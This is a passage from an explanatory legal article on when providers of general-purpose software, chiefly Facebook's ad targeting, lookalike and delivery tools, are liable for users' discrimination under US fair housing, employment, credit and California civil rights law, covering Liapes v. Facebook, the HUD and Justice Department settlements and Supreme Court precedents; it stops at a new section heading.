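# When the Provider of a General-Purpose Tool Is Liable for Its Users' Discrimination

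## What does it mean for a provider to be liable for a user's discrimination?

Anti-discrimination laws forbid landlords, employers, lenders and other businesses to turn people away, or treat them worse, because of a protected trait, meaning a characteristic the particular law covers, such as race, sex or disability. Congress wrote the main American statutes in the 1960s and 1970s, when a landlord who wanted to keep some group out had to do most of the work in person, perhaps with the help of a newspaper advertisement. Today, software can do much of that work by choosing who sees the listing and ranking the people who apply.

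Landlords, employers and advertisers usually use software that another company makes and runs. That company is the provider, and they are the users. A general-purpose tool serves many kinds of users for many purposes, most of them lawful. When a user discriminates with such a tool, the people harmed may sue the provider as well as the user, or instead. Holding the provider liable means making it answer for the harm in court, typically by paying damages or changing the product. Nearly all the law on this is American, and the best-known rulings concern Facebook, whose tools let advertisers choose an audience by age and gender.

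Suppose a landlord owns a building of forty apartments and wants no tenants with children. She finds her tenants with software from a company that has thousands of other customers, and she uses it so that families never see her listings or never get past the application form. She has broken federal law, which forbids refusing to rent to someone because of "familial status", roughly meaning that a child under 18 lives in the household. Whether the software company has broken the law too depends on three questions:

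1. Did anybody discriminate unlawfully? If the law leaves the landlord free to refuse families, there is normally nothing for the company to have helped with.
2. Was it the company's own act, or the landlord's act with the company's help? The plaintiff (the person suing) has to prove different things in each case.
3. Does an immunity or a procedural rule stop the claim anyway? The immunity that matters most is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. A plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a real injury of her own.

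A provider can avoid liability with a single successful defense. Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued the company in 2020, alleging that it kept insurance ads from women and older people. The trial judge ruled for Facebook on three grounds. He found that its tools were neutral, that Liapes had not alleged enough to show that it knowingly helped advertisers discriminate, and that Section 230 barred her claims in any case. In September 2023, the California Court of Appeal reversed on all three in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* and rejected Facebook's argument that she lacked standing.

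### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Disparate treatment, also called intentional discrimination, means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Suppose two couples apply for the same $1,500 apartment, and each earns $6,000 a month and has a clean rental record. The landlord accepts the couple without children and rejects the other because they have a seven-year-old. That one rejection is disparate treatment, and no statistics are needed to show it. It is still disparate treatment if the landlord has nothing against children but rejects families because she thinks they cost more in repairs.

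A scoring program that takes ten points off every household with a child makes what lawyers call an explicit classification, meaning that it expressly sorts people by a protected trait. A business reason generally does not make this lawful. The California Court of Appeal quoted an earlier court's statement that the "quest for profit maximization can never serve as an excuse" for discriminating among customers. It also cited a case about a car wash that unlawfully gave women a discount. A discount for anyone wearing a shirt of a certain color would have been lawful, because any customer can put on the shirt.

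Disparate impact is an unjustified unequal effect of a rule that does not mention a protected trait. Suppose the landlord drops her ban on children and allows at most two people in each two-bedroom apartment. Of 100 childless households that apply, 90 fit within the limit, but only 20 of 100 households with children do. That gap is enough to make her justify the limit, even if she never thought about children when she set it. The federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a test for such cases by regulation in 2013. She has to show that the limit is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as staying within the capacity of the plumbing. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder rule, such as three people per apartment, would serve that purpose.

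California's main civil rights statute requires intentional discrimination, so a plaintiff cannot win under it by showing unequal effects alone. But the Court of Appeal noted that unequal effects may still be evidence that the defendant meant to discriminate.

Federal agencies have spent 2026 retreating from disparate impact. In April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for lenders, removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page, the credit statute does not recognize disparate impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from its audit office. In January HUD (2026) proposed deleting its 2013 disparate impact test, and in August, with that proposal still pending, it proposed similar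 cuts to its rules for recipients of federal housing money. Officials at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal employment laws, have sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring practices that discriminate inadvertently, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

HUD mainly argues that liability for effects pushes organizations to count people by race and adjust their decisions by race, which the law itself forbids. Civil rights groups reply that much discrimination is no longer open, so a law limited to open or provable intent will miss it. Two of them sued the CFPB on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organizations representing them, quotes a lawyer there on bias that persists in "new and disguised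 ways in the age of AI-enhanced financial products".

However, agencies cannot repeal statutes, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* accordingly predicts that repeal would leave the protection in place but make it harder to enforce. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, as Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. This dispute does not affect a plaintiff who can point to an explicit classification, because she is alleging disparate treatment.

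### Which laws apply, and to whom

Six statutes often come up in disputes over provider liability. They differ in the area of life they cover, whom they bind, and whether they prohibit age discrimination.

| Law | Covers | Binds | Protects age? | Are unequal effects enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Selling, renting, financing and advertising homes | Landlords, sellers, brokers, lenders, publishers of housing ads | No, but it protects families with children | Yes |
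| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employment | Employers with 15 or more workers, employment agencies, unions | No | Yes |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Employment | Employers with 20 or more workers, employment agencies, unions | Yes, from 40 up | Yes, with a broader defense for employers |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Credit | Creditors | Yes, for anyone old enough to sign a contract | Disputed |
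| Unruh Civil Rights Act (California, 1959) | Services of businesses | All business establishments | Yes, through court rulings | No |
| D.C. Human Rights Act (1977) | Housing, jobs, education, services open to the public | Landlords, employers, schools, businesses that serve the public | Yes, from 18 up | Yes |

For a software company, it matters whom each law binds. The central section of the Fair Housing Act, the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, makes it unlawful to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" it, because of race, color, religion, sex, familial status or national origin (a parallel provision covers disability). The section doesn't name any class of wrongdoer, so a plaintiff can argue that a company that never owned an apartment has made one unavailable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead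 applies to "any creditor." The definition, reproduced on the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, includes people who regularly extend credit or arrange for it. A bank plainly qualifies, but a platform that shows the bank's ads can argue that it neither extends credit nor arranges for it.

Employment law raises the same difficulty. Title VII prohibits discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, according to *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*, a briefing by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. But a company that sells hiring software is usually not the applicant's employer, and it may not be an employment agency or a union either. California's Unruh Act is much broader on this point. It covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", and California courts have included online businesses.

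The Fair Housing Act also separately bans discriminatory advertising, and this ban is the clearest example of Congress imposing a duty on intermediaries. No one may "make, print, or publish" a housing ad that indicates a preference or limitation based on a protected trait, or cause someone else to do so. HUD's *Advertising and Marketing* guidance applies the ban to newspapers and directories as well as to the people who place the ads.

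The ban applies even to some landlords whom the Act otherwise allows to discriminate. Under the U.S. Code's *Effective dates of certain prohibitions*, an owner who lives in one unit of a building for no more than four families is exempt from most of the Act's rules on renting, but not from the advertising ban. If the landlord had four apartments instead of forty and lived in one of them, federal housing law would let her refuse a family with children. But if she advertised "no children" in a newspaper, she and the newspaper would both be breaking that law.

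Age shows best how much turns on the choice of statute. Imagine an advertiser who sets an ad to reach only people aged 18 to 45:

- For an apartment, the federal Fair Housing Act has nothing against the age limit, because age is not on its list. In Washington the D.C. Human Rights Act does cover age in housing.
- For a job, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects the excluded people, who are all over 40. If the advertiser flips the setting to reach only people over 45, that statute no longer helps those left out, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that employers may favor older workers over younger ones.
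- For a loan, the credit statute covers age, but only for an "applicant" and only against a creditor. Someone who never saw the ad has not applied. The CFPB's regulation also bans discouraging people from applying, and since July that ban focuses on statements of intent to discriminate.
- For insurance in California, the Unruh Act's text does not mention age, but the courts treat its list of traits as illustrative and forbid arbitrary age discrimination. They do allow distinctions with a strong public policy behind them, such as a bank's higher interest rates for older savers.

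The law for the landlord has also changed over time. The California Supreme Court held in 1982 that an apartment owner who excluded families with children had violated the Unruh Act. Congress did not add familial status to the Fair Housing Act until 1988, so in the years between, the same refusal could be illegal under California law but lawful under the federal statute.

### Permitting, offering, recommending, performing

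An affordance is something a tool's design makes possible or easy. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and designers later applied it to products. A flat plate on a door, for example, affords pushing. Software has affordances too, and how closely a provider is involved in what users do with them can vary widely.

A landlord might use software to advertise an apartment. If it gives her a blank box for the description and she types that children are not welcome, the company that makes the software has permitted the exclusion, much as a maker of notepaper would. If it has a menu that hides the listing from parents, the company offers the exclusion, because somebody there decided to build that menu. If the setup guide suggests that owners of older buildings leave families out, the company recommends the exclusion. If the program detects that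 childless couples respond more often and shows the listing only to them, with no instruction from the landlord, the company performs the exclusion.

These differences bear on whose act the discrimination was. With the blank box, the only discriminatory choice is the landlord's. A menu is some evidence that the company knew what users could do with it, though the menu may also have innocent uses (a toy shop has good reason to look for parents). Advice to exclude families looks like encouragement, which is one way of becoming liable for another person's wrong. A company whose own program screens out families faces a claim that it discriminated itself.

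In practice the categories overlap. When the landlord picks "hide from parents" on a menu, the company's computers do the hiding. Facebook argued that it had merely followed its advertisers' selections, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Facebook sends the ads and could refuse to. If other courts follow that reasoning, a provider that runs its tool as a continuing service will be more exposed to liability than one that sells a copy and has no further involvement.

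### What an early ruling decides

Most of the important decisions about ad platforms came before any trial. Early in a lawsuit, before either side has presented evidence, the defendant can file a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California state courts. The judge then assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, but not the plaintiff's legal conclusions. The judge asks whether those facts would amount to a violation, and a federal judge also asks whether the allegations are plausible.

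The Court of Appeal held that if Facebook did what Liapes described, she has a claim under the Unruh Act, and Section 230 does not block it. Because the decision is published, it binds California's trial courts, but it is not a finding that Facebook discriminated against her. Facebook argued that its policies forbade advertisers to discriminate, that Liapes had quoted its training materials out of context, and that she might have received other ads worth more to her. The judges declined to weigh these arguments and said Facebook could develop its evidence later. They also accepted some allegations that Liapes made only "upon information and belief", meaning that she had grounds to suspect them but no direct knowledge, because Facebook held the facts.

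A dismissal can be more informative about the law than a ruling that lets the case proceed. A judge who dismisses a case has assumed the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and still found no claim, although sometimes the complaint just alleges too few facts and the plaintiff may rewrite it. If the case proceeds, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which is expensive and embarrassing for the provider. Many companies settle around then, so no court establishes what the software did.

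## What did Facebook's advertising tools let advertisers do?

The court opinions that describe Facebook's advertising system come from early rulings, so they recount what the plaintiffs alleged. The account of the menus is still fairly reliable, because any would-be advertiser could open them, and journalists and government investigators did so and submitted test ads. On appeal in the Liapes case, Facebook did not dispute that women and older people had not been shown some insurance ads. The algorithms are harder to study because outsiders cannot inspect them, so plaintiffs have relied on experiments with test ads and on what Facebook's staff have acknowledged.

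### Targeting: who may see the ad

Facebook, Inc., now Meta Platforms, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Its advertising revenue was about $114.9 billion in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022), which opened a lawsuit that the company settled the same day. Advertisers pay partly for control over who sees an ad. They use Facebook's tools to choose who may see it, a step called targeting. Facebook's algorithm then chooses who within that audience actually sees it, a step called delivery.

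Facebook requires users to give a birth date and a gender when they join, and both become ad settings. Suppose the landlord with forty apartments had advertised one of them on Facebook in 2017. She would have had to set an age range, a gender and a location. The defaults were all genders and ages 18 to 65 and over, so any adult in the area could be eligible to see the ad unless she narrowed those settings, which took a few clicks on a drop-down menu. She could also exclude people in a neighborhood, either by drawing a line around it on a map or by zip code, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz describes. In a segregated city, that can exclude most Black residents without any mention of race.

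Advertisers could then use optional categories to include or exclude people. According to the California Court of Appeal, there were thousands of these. ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, an October 2016 investigation, found that Facebook placed its users in nearly 50,000 categories. The landlord could have chosen among parents sorted by the age of their children, from "parents with toddlers (01-02 years)" up to teenagers, or used a single category called "Parents (All)". In November 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook approved rental ads that excluded "Parents (All)" along with several categories of mothers. Other rental ads that month excluded people with an "interest" in Judaism, Sunni Islam, wheelchair ramps or American Sign Language. Landlords could also include only users whom Facebook had classified as "Childfree", an example given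 in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook settles lawsuit stemming from HUD discrimination complaint*.

Users had not necessarily told Facebook about the traits that advertisers could target. Rosemarie Vargas, a New York renter, alleged that the company had inferred from her activity that she was a disabled single mother of Hispanic descent. In her case, *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, distinguished between traits that Facebook requires everyone to supply, such as age and gender, and traits that it infers by running algorithms over its data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, that data included the names of groups people had joined (such as "Single Black Mothers"), the skin tone they chose for their cartoon avatars, their visits to shops, and the same kinds of information about their friends.

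The most contested of the inferred categories was "ethnic affinity". Facebook said that it assigned people an affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked, and that this was different from race, which it did not ask about. But it listed the category under "Demographics", and when ProPublica asked why, Facebook said it planned to move it. In March 2016 a Facebook executive had told a conference panel that the system "knows who is in the African American demographic".

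Facebook also taught advertisers to move away from the open default. Blueprint, its training program, suggested that a bridal shop might reach out to women and a beard-grooming business to men. It also suggested that any business whose current customers were mostly women consider setting its audience "to reach women and exclude men". By the same logic, an insurer with mostly male customers could exclude women, and Liapes named ads that did so. Health IQ's went only to men aged 30 to 64, and National Family Assurance's only to men aged 30 to 49. She also named an ad from Ladder that went to people aged 25 to 45, which excluded her at 48. Vargas and her fellow plaintiffs added that Facebook promoted its tools with "success stories" from a housing developer, a mortgage lender and a search tool for rentals, among others. Facebook therefore allegedly knew that it had customers in fields where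 excluding people by sex or family status is illegal.

### Lookalikes and delivery: Facebook's own choices

Instead of picking categories, an advertiser could give Facebook a sample of people. The sample might be a list of customers' email addresses, recent visitors to the advertiser's website or app, or users who had engaged with its posts. Facebook then ran an algorithm to find other users who resembled the sample, and it called the result a Lookalike Audience. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of an advertiser who submits a list of its 100 best customers and gets back a much larger pool of similar users.

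This feature could exclude people even if the advertiser selected no exclusions. If the landlord uploaded a list of her current tenants, none of whom had children, Facebook would look for similar people. Whether that excluded parents would depend on which traits the algorithm considered. According to the complaint, Facebook acknowledged in 2018 and 2019 that the tool used race, sex, religion, age and zip code, among other things. Liapes also alleged that a sample skewed toward men or young people would produce a lookalike audience skewed the same way.

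Delivery starts after the advertiser has chosen an audience. In the Liapes opinion's example, an advertiser selects an audience of 500,000 but buys only 50,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of the ad to one user). At least 450,000 of the people selected will never see the ad, so Facebook has to choose who does.

When there is room for an ad in someone's feed, Facebook holds an auction among the ads that person is eligible to see. It combines each advertiser's bid with a score for the ad's quality and an estimate of how likely the person is to click or otherwise respond, and the ad with the highest total wins. Suppose a landlord excludes nobody and bids the same amount for everybody, but childless couples click on apartment ads like hers more often than parents do. Facebook's estimate will be higher for the couples, so her ad will win more auctions for their feeds than for parents'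 feeds, though she did not choose this and may never find out.

The weight of protected traits in these estimates is disputed. Liapes alleged that age and gender weigh more heavily than any other data. According to the federal complaint, Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were among the variables it used. The company's general answer is that it wants ads to be relevant because people click on relevant ads.

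### ProPublica's test and Facebook's first promises

The public controversy began in October 2016, when ProPublica's reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at house hunters, and excluded anyone with an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it 15 minutes later. The test showed that the exclusion worked and that Facebook's review had not caught it. The reporters later clarified that the ad was not for housing, so the Fair Housing Act probably did not forbid it.

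Facebook replied that its policies prohibited discrimination and that exclusion had legitimate uses. An advertiser might run a campaign in English that excludes the Hispanic group, then compare the results with those of the same campaign in Spanish. That is a real use, but it doesn't explain why the option had to be available for apartment ads. ProPublica pointed out that *The New York Times* had agreed to review housing ads before publication after a successful suit against it in 1989. The newspaper used software to reject phrases such as "no kids" and flag vaguer ones, such as "near churches", for a person to check.

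Two weeks after the article, Facebook said it would stop letting advertisers filter by ethnicity in ads for housing, jobs and credit, according to the wire report *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). In February 2017 it announced an automated system to spot discriminatory ads and said housing advertisers would have to certify that they were complying with the law. In late 2016 or in 2017, it also renamed "ethnic affinity" as "multicultural affinity" but kept the same groups.

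ProPublica (2017) tested that November whether Facebook had kept its promises. This time the reporters bought dozens of ads for rental housing, which the first test had not covered. They excluded African Americans, Jewish people and people interested in wheelchair ramps, among others, and Facebook approved every ad within minutes. Eight days later Facebook "temporarily" removed all options to exclude people by ethnicity. The federal complaint alleges that in January and February 2018 Facebook was still approving housing ads that excluded parents or were limited to one sex.

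### Washington State, 2018

The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which later reached the first binding agreement with Facebook, opened an investigation in November 2016 because of the ProPublica article. Facebook's menu let advertisers exclude ethnic minorities but had no option for excluding white people. Investigators created 20 fake ads for nightclubs, restaurants, lending, insurance, jobs and apartments, each of which excluded one or more ethnic minorities, and Facebook approved all 20.

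The office challenged the exclusion menus as an unfair business practice and a violation of the state's civil rights law. In July 2018 Facebook signed an "assurance of discontinuance", a promise filed in court to stop a practice. It had 90 days to remove the options to exclude people by race, creed, color, national origin, veteran or military status, sexual orientation or disability. The promise covered ads for housing, credit, jobs, insurance and "public accommodations", meaning any business open to the public, such as a restaurant or hospital. Facebook also paid $90,000 in costs and fees. The agreement bound it only in Washington, but the company chose to make the change nationwide. Facebook told the press that it was already doing what the state wanted. According to the Associated Press' *Deal requires Facebook to end discriminatory ad targeting*, it had announced in April that it had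 removed thousands of exclusion categories.

Two kinds of targeting remained possible. The list of traits left out sex and age, so an insurer could still restrict an ad to men in their thirties and forties. The state's announcement also concerned only options to exclude groups, and an advertiser can get much the same result by including only one group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook let housing advertisers target by "multicultural affinity" until at least 2019.

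### The civil rights groups' suit, 2018–2019

The National Fair Housing Alliance and several other civil rights organizations sued Facebook in federal court in New York in March 2018, under the Fair Housing Act and other civil rights laws. They argued that Facebook had broken the law by creating its targeting options and offering them to housing advertisers. Facebook settled with them in March 2019, and also with the American Civil Liberties Union and others who had separate complaints about job and credit ads. The ACLU (2019) expected the resulting changes to take effect that September, but according to a later agreement with the government, several took effect in December.

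This settlement went much further than Washington's on housing, jobs and credit:

- Facebook agreed to remove discriminatory targeting options for these ads. For housing, that meant any option whose name described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one.
- It agreed to build a separate version of the lookalike tool, which it called Special Ad Audience, that would not consider sex, age, religious views, zip code or membership in Facebook groups.
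- It began putting active housing ads in a searchable public library, so that someone outside an ad's audience could still find it.

Facebook created a restricted version of its tool for ads in three regulated fields and kept the gender toggle for all other ads, so a bridal shop could still advertise only to women. This spares the lawful uses, but it works only if Facebook can tell which ads belong in the restricted version. An apartment ad that is treated as an ordinary ad has all the old options. Facebook therefore also committed to identifying housing ads before approving them, by software or human review, but the Justice Department later alleged that it still had no effective way of doing so.

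The settlement did not cover insurance ads generally, so neither it nor Washington's agreement stopped insurers from excluding people by age and sex, the practice Liapes challenged.

The 2019 settlement also did not change how Facebook delivered ads. Facebook could still use the same algorithm to choose which people in a lawfully selected audience saw an apartment ad.

### The federal case, 2019–2022

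HUD had filed its own complaint with its fair housing office in August 2018. On March 28, 2019, days after Facebook announced the deal with the civil rights groups, HUD charged the company with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination (HUD 2019). A charge is a formal accusation, made after HUD investigates and finds reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law. A judge still has to decide whether they did. HUD objected to the targeting categories, the map tool, the lookalike tool, and the delivery algorithm.

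In April, Facebook used its right to have a federal court hear the charge instead of a HUD judge. The Justice Department then had 30 days by law to sue. The two sides agreed to extend the deadline and spent more than three years negotiating. On June 21, 2022, the department filed its complaint and a signed settlement together.

In its complaint, the department alleged both intentional discrimination and unjustified unequal effects for each of three features: the trait-based menus, both versions of the lookalike tool, and ad delivery. It had tested delivery with its own experiment, using real ads for houses in two adjacent towns north of New York City, one more than 60% African-American and the other more than 90% white. It showed the ads to an audience with equal numbers of Black and white users matched for income, age and sex. Over more than 80,000 deliveries, Facebook's algorithm steered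 ads for each town disproportionately toward users of the race that predominated there. The department had not targeted anyone by race, so the menus could not explain the result. It called the difference substantial in its complaint but gave no figure, and Facebook never had to respond to the experiment in court.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta, as the company was by then called, accepted these terms:

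| Feature | What Meta agreed to do for housing ads |
|---|---|
| Targeting menus | Keep the 2019 limits, and give the government 30 days to object before adding any new option |
| Special Ad Audience | Stop using it by December 31, 2022, and not bring back the original lookalike tool |
| Delivery | Build a system to reduce the gap, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity, between the audience eligible for an ad and the people who see it |
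| Identifying housing ads | Report every four months on how many ads its checks had missed or wrongly flagged |
| Penalty | Pay $115,054 |

The penalty was the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, an amount Meta's advertising business took in every 32 seconds in 2021. The change to ad delivery mattered more to the government, because no earlier agreement had addressed delivery. But the new system covers only sex and race or ethnicity, while the complaint had alleged discrimination on all seven traits in the Act. Meta can no longer offer a landlord a menu for excluding parents, but the agreement doesn't require it to measure whether its algorithm shows the landlord's ad to fewer parents.

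If the two sides had not agreed by December 2022 on how far the new system had to shrink the gaps, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. They did agree, and Meta was placed under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2023 announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, was to check Meta's figures every four months. Meta also volunteered to extend the changes to job and credit ads, as Ebadolahi (2025) reports in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. Researchers have tested whether the changes reduced discrimination.

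None of these settlements sets a precedent. The New York judge who approved the last one did not have to decide whether Meta had discriminated. In a joint filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), the two sides told the judge that the test was whether the deal was fair, reasonable and consistent with the public interest. In the same filing, Meta denied every allegation and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct. Another platform with the same menus is not bound by these settlements and could make the same argument.

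## When does the provider itself discriminate?

The Facebook settlements set no precedent, so the closest guidance on when a provider itself intentionally discriminates comes from older Supreme Court cases about employers and state governments, and from two early rulings on Meta's tools, one in California and one in Washington, D.C. The judges in both Meta rulings assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

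### Openly sorting people by a protected trait

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required women to contribute 14.84% more than men to their pensions, because women live longer on average and their pensions therefore cost more. In *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the average was correct but ruled against the department because Title VII, the federal employment statute, protects individuals. Many of the department's 2,000 women would not live as long as the average man, and they took home less pay throughout their careers without any compensating benefit in retirement.

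The justices rejected the department's argument that it had sorted people by life expectancy, which is not a protected trait, because life expectancy depends on many things and the department had looked only at sex. They also rejected its argument that equal contributions would force men to subsidize women, reasoning that every group plan involves subsidies, since healthy members pay for sick ones, and that Title VII has no defense based on cost. But they let the department keep the extra money it had already collected, because pension managers could reasonably have thought such plans lawful.

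In 1982 a battery manufacturer, Johnson Controls, barred women from jobs that would expose them to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. The company wanted to protect fetuses, after eight employees had become pregnant while they had high levels of lead in their blood. Because the purpose seemed benign, the lower courts treated the policy as a neutral rule that happened to affect women more, and they upheld it as a business necessity. Justice Blackmun (1991) rejected that approach for the Supreme Court in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.*, writing that whether a policy discriminates on its face "does not depend on why the employer discriminates". The policy excluded fertile women but let fertile men decide whether to take the risk, although lead harms men's reproductive systems too. The company's only possible defense was that sex was a "bona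 fide occupational qualification", a narrow exception for traits a worker needs in order to do the job. The Court rejected that defense because fertile women can make batteries.

By the same logic, a rental-scoring program that deducts points from households with children openly classifies them by family status, even if its maker only wants to protect children from lead paint. The company would avoid liability only if the statute had an exception or did not apply to it.

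### Neutral rules with unequal effects

A rule that does not mention a protected trait is much harder to challenge as discrimination. Massachusetts used to rank any veteran who passed its civil service exam above every non-veteran. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, and Helen Feeney, a state employee who kept losing out to veterans with lower scores, sued for sex discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled for the state.

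The justices conceded that the legislators must have known what the preference would do to women. Among adults in Massachusetts, 47% of men were veterans, compared with 0.8% of women. But the justices held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a rule at least in part "because of" its harm to a group, "not merely 'in spite of'" that harm. In a footnote, they added that when the harm is inevitable, a court may draw a strong inference that the legislators wanted it. They declined to do so here because the preference also disadvantaged many men and the state had consistently counted women who had served in the military as veterans. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He thought that because the effect was so lopsided, Massachusetts should have had to prove that sex played no part.

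*Feeney* was a constitutional case about a government, but courts have also used its definition of purpose in cases under the civil rights statutes. Suppose the rental software ranks applicants by how long they have stayed at each address, and families with young children tend to rank lower because they have recently moved to get more space. If the company notices this and keeps the rule because long stays predict reliable rent, it is acting in spite of the effect. If it keeps the rule because landlords like getting fewer families, it is acting because of the effect, and that is disparate treatment even though the word "child" appears nowhere in the code. The justices in *Feeney* also recognized that a rule that looks neutral can be a thin disguise for discrimination. A court may conclude that a rule was never neutral if no neutral reason can plausibly explain its effect, as would probably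 be the case if the software subtracted points for buying diapers.

Plaintiffs seldom have a memo that admits to the motive. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court therefore set out three steps for building a case from circumstantial evidence:

1. The plaintiff shows facts that suggest discrimination. For instance, she was qualified for a job and the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances.
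2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for the decision.
3. The plaintiff gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext.

The steps are mostly useful after both sides have gathered evidence, when a judge has to decide whether a trial is needed. A plaintiff does not need them to get past a motion to dismiss, or at all if she has direct evidence, such as a policy that openly excludes women. They therefore matter less in many software cases than in ordinary employment cases, where the employer's motive has to be inferred. If a court orders a software company to hand over its program's inputs and "gender" is one of them, the plaintiff can point to it directly. The steps are more useful against a company whose program contains no protected trait but whose stated reason for some rule looks false.

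In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that plaintiffs from a majority group need no extra evidence at step one, since Title VII protects "any individual". Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her existing job to a gay man. Lower courts had dismissed her claim because she had no evidence that her employer was the "unusual" kind that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court's reasoning would also apply to the bridal shop that Facebook's training program advised to advertise to women. A man who sued over such an ad would face the same standard of proof as a woman who sued over an insurance ad, though he might have a harder time showing that he had lost anything. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote separately that he doubted whether courts should use the three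 steps to decide which cases go to trial.

### The menu, the instruction and the algorithm

California's Unruh Act requires intentional discrimination, so Samantha Liapes had to allege it. Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and at most affected women and older people more than others. The trial judge agreed, because the default audience for an ad included all adults of every gender. The California Court of Appeal disagreed. "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender," the judges wrote, and tools that rely on those traits are not neutral. On that view, the case resembled *Johnson Controls* rather than *Feeney*, and Liapes did not have to prove that Facebook meant to harm women.

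The judges looked at everything Facebook allegedly did, from collecting users' birth dates to sending the ads. Three of those acts are worth separating because the case for calling them the provider's own discrimination is stronger for some than for others.

**Offering a menu.** Suppose a landlord opens her ad settings, sees an option to exclude parents, and ignores it. It would be odd to say that the company has already treated parents worse, since none of them missed an ad. But the company did record which users are parents and choose to let advertisers filter them out. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, the California Court of Appeal counted the menu against Facebook, along with its advice to narrow the default audience. The court also compared Facebook to Roommates.com, a website that asked people looking for a room about their sex and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide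 which listings they saw. Because Liapes also alleged that insurers had used the menu and that she had missed ads as a result, the court did not have to decide whether offering a menu that nobody misuses could violate the law.

Suppose a landlord ticks a box to exclude parents, and the company hides her ad from them. Facebook argued that in such cases it only follows instructions. The judges answered that because Facebook could refuse, it knowingly sends a discriminatory ad.

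A rental agent who turns away families on a landlord's instructions has discriminated too, and following orders is no defense. This supports holding a provider liable when it could have refused a user's discriminatory instruction but carried it out. However, nearly every online service can refuse a customer. If that power were enough, an email company could be liable for delivering a landlord's rejection letter.

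Facebook seems to differ from other providers because it had to use the protected trait to do what the advertiser asked. An email company can deliver a letter without knowing whether the recipient has children. To show an ad only to men aged 30 to 49, Facebook had to check each user's recorded gender and age and withhold the ad from everyone who did not match. Advertisers also gave this instruction through a setting that Facebook's software could read, so the company could have blocked it automatically for insurance ads, as it eventually did for housing ads. The judges did not put it quite this way, but this reasoning supports their conclusion better than the power to refuse does on its own.

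Facebook's reply that it follows advertisers' instructions does not work when its own algorithm sorts users without any instruction. Liapes alleged that both ad delivery and the Lookalike Audience tool relied on age and gender even when the advertiser had restricted neither.

An example shows how this connects to *Manhart*. Suppose an insurer excludes nobody and offers $10 for each click. Facebook estimates that a man has a 2% chance of clicking, and that a woman with the same age, interests and history has a 1.5% chance. Leaving aside the score for ad quality, the ad is worth 20 cents in his feed and 15 cents in hers, so it will beat a rival ad worth 18 cents in his feed but lose to it in hers. If Facebook changed her recorded gender and ran the auction again, she would see the insurance ad.

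In *Manhart* the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the employer had treated a person in a way that "but for that person's sex, would be different". This is often impossible to know when a human makes the decision, but if an algorithm takes sex as an input, an engineer can change the input and see whether the result changes. It also doesn't help the provider that its estimates might be accurate on average. The mortality tables in *Manhart* were accurate too, and the Court still ruled against the employer. An average can be wrong about an individual, and many women are more interested in buying life insurance than the average man.

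Suppose Facebook deletes gender from the inputs, but the algorithm still gives men more of the insurance ads because it has learned that people who follow certain sports teams click on them. Changing a woman's recorded gender would no longer change which ads she sees. To prove disparate treatment, she would have to show that Facebook chose those inputs because they favor men, which is the question in *Feeney*, or that they are a disguise for gender. Most plaintiffs will find this very hard, because the algorithm's designers usually want clicks and do not care who clicks.

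### Why profit was no excuse

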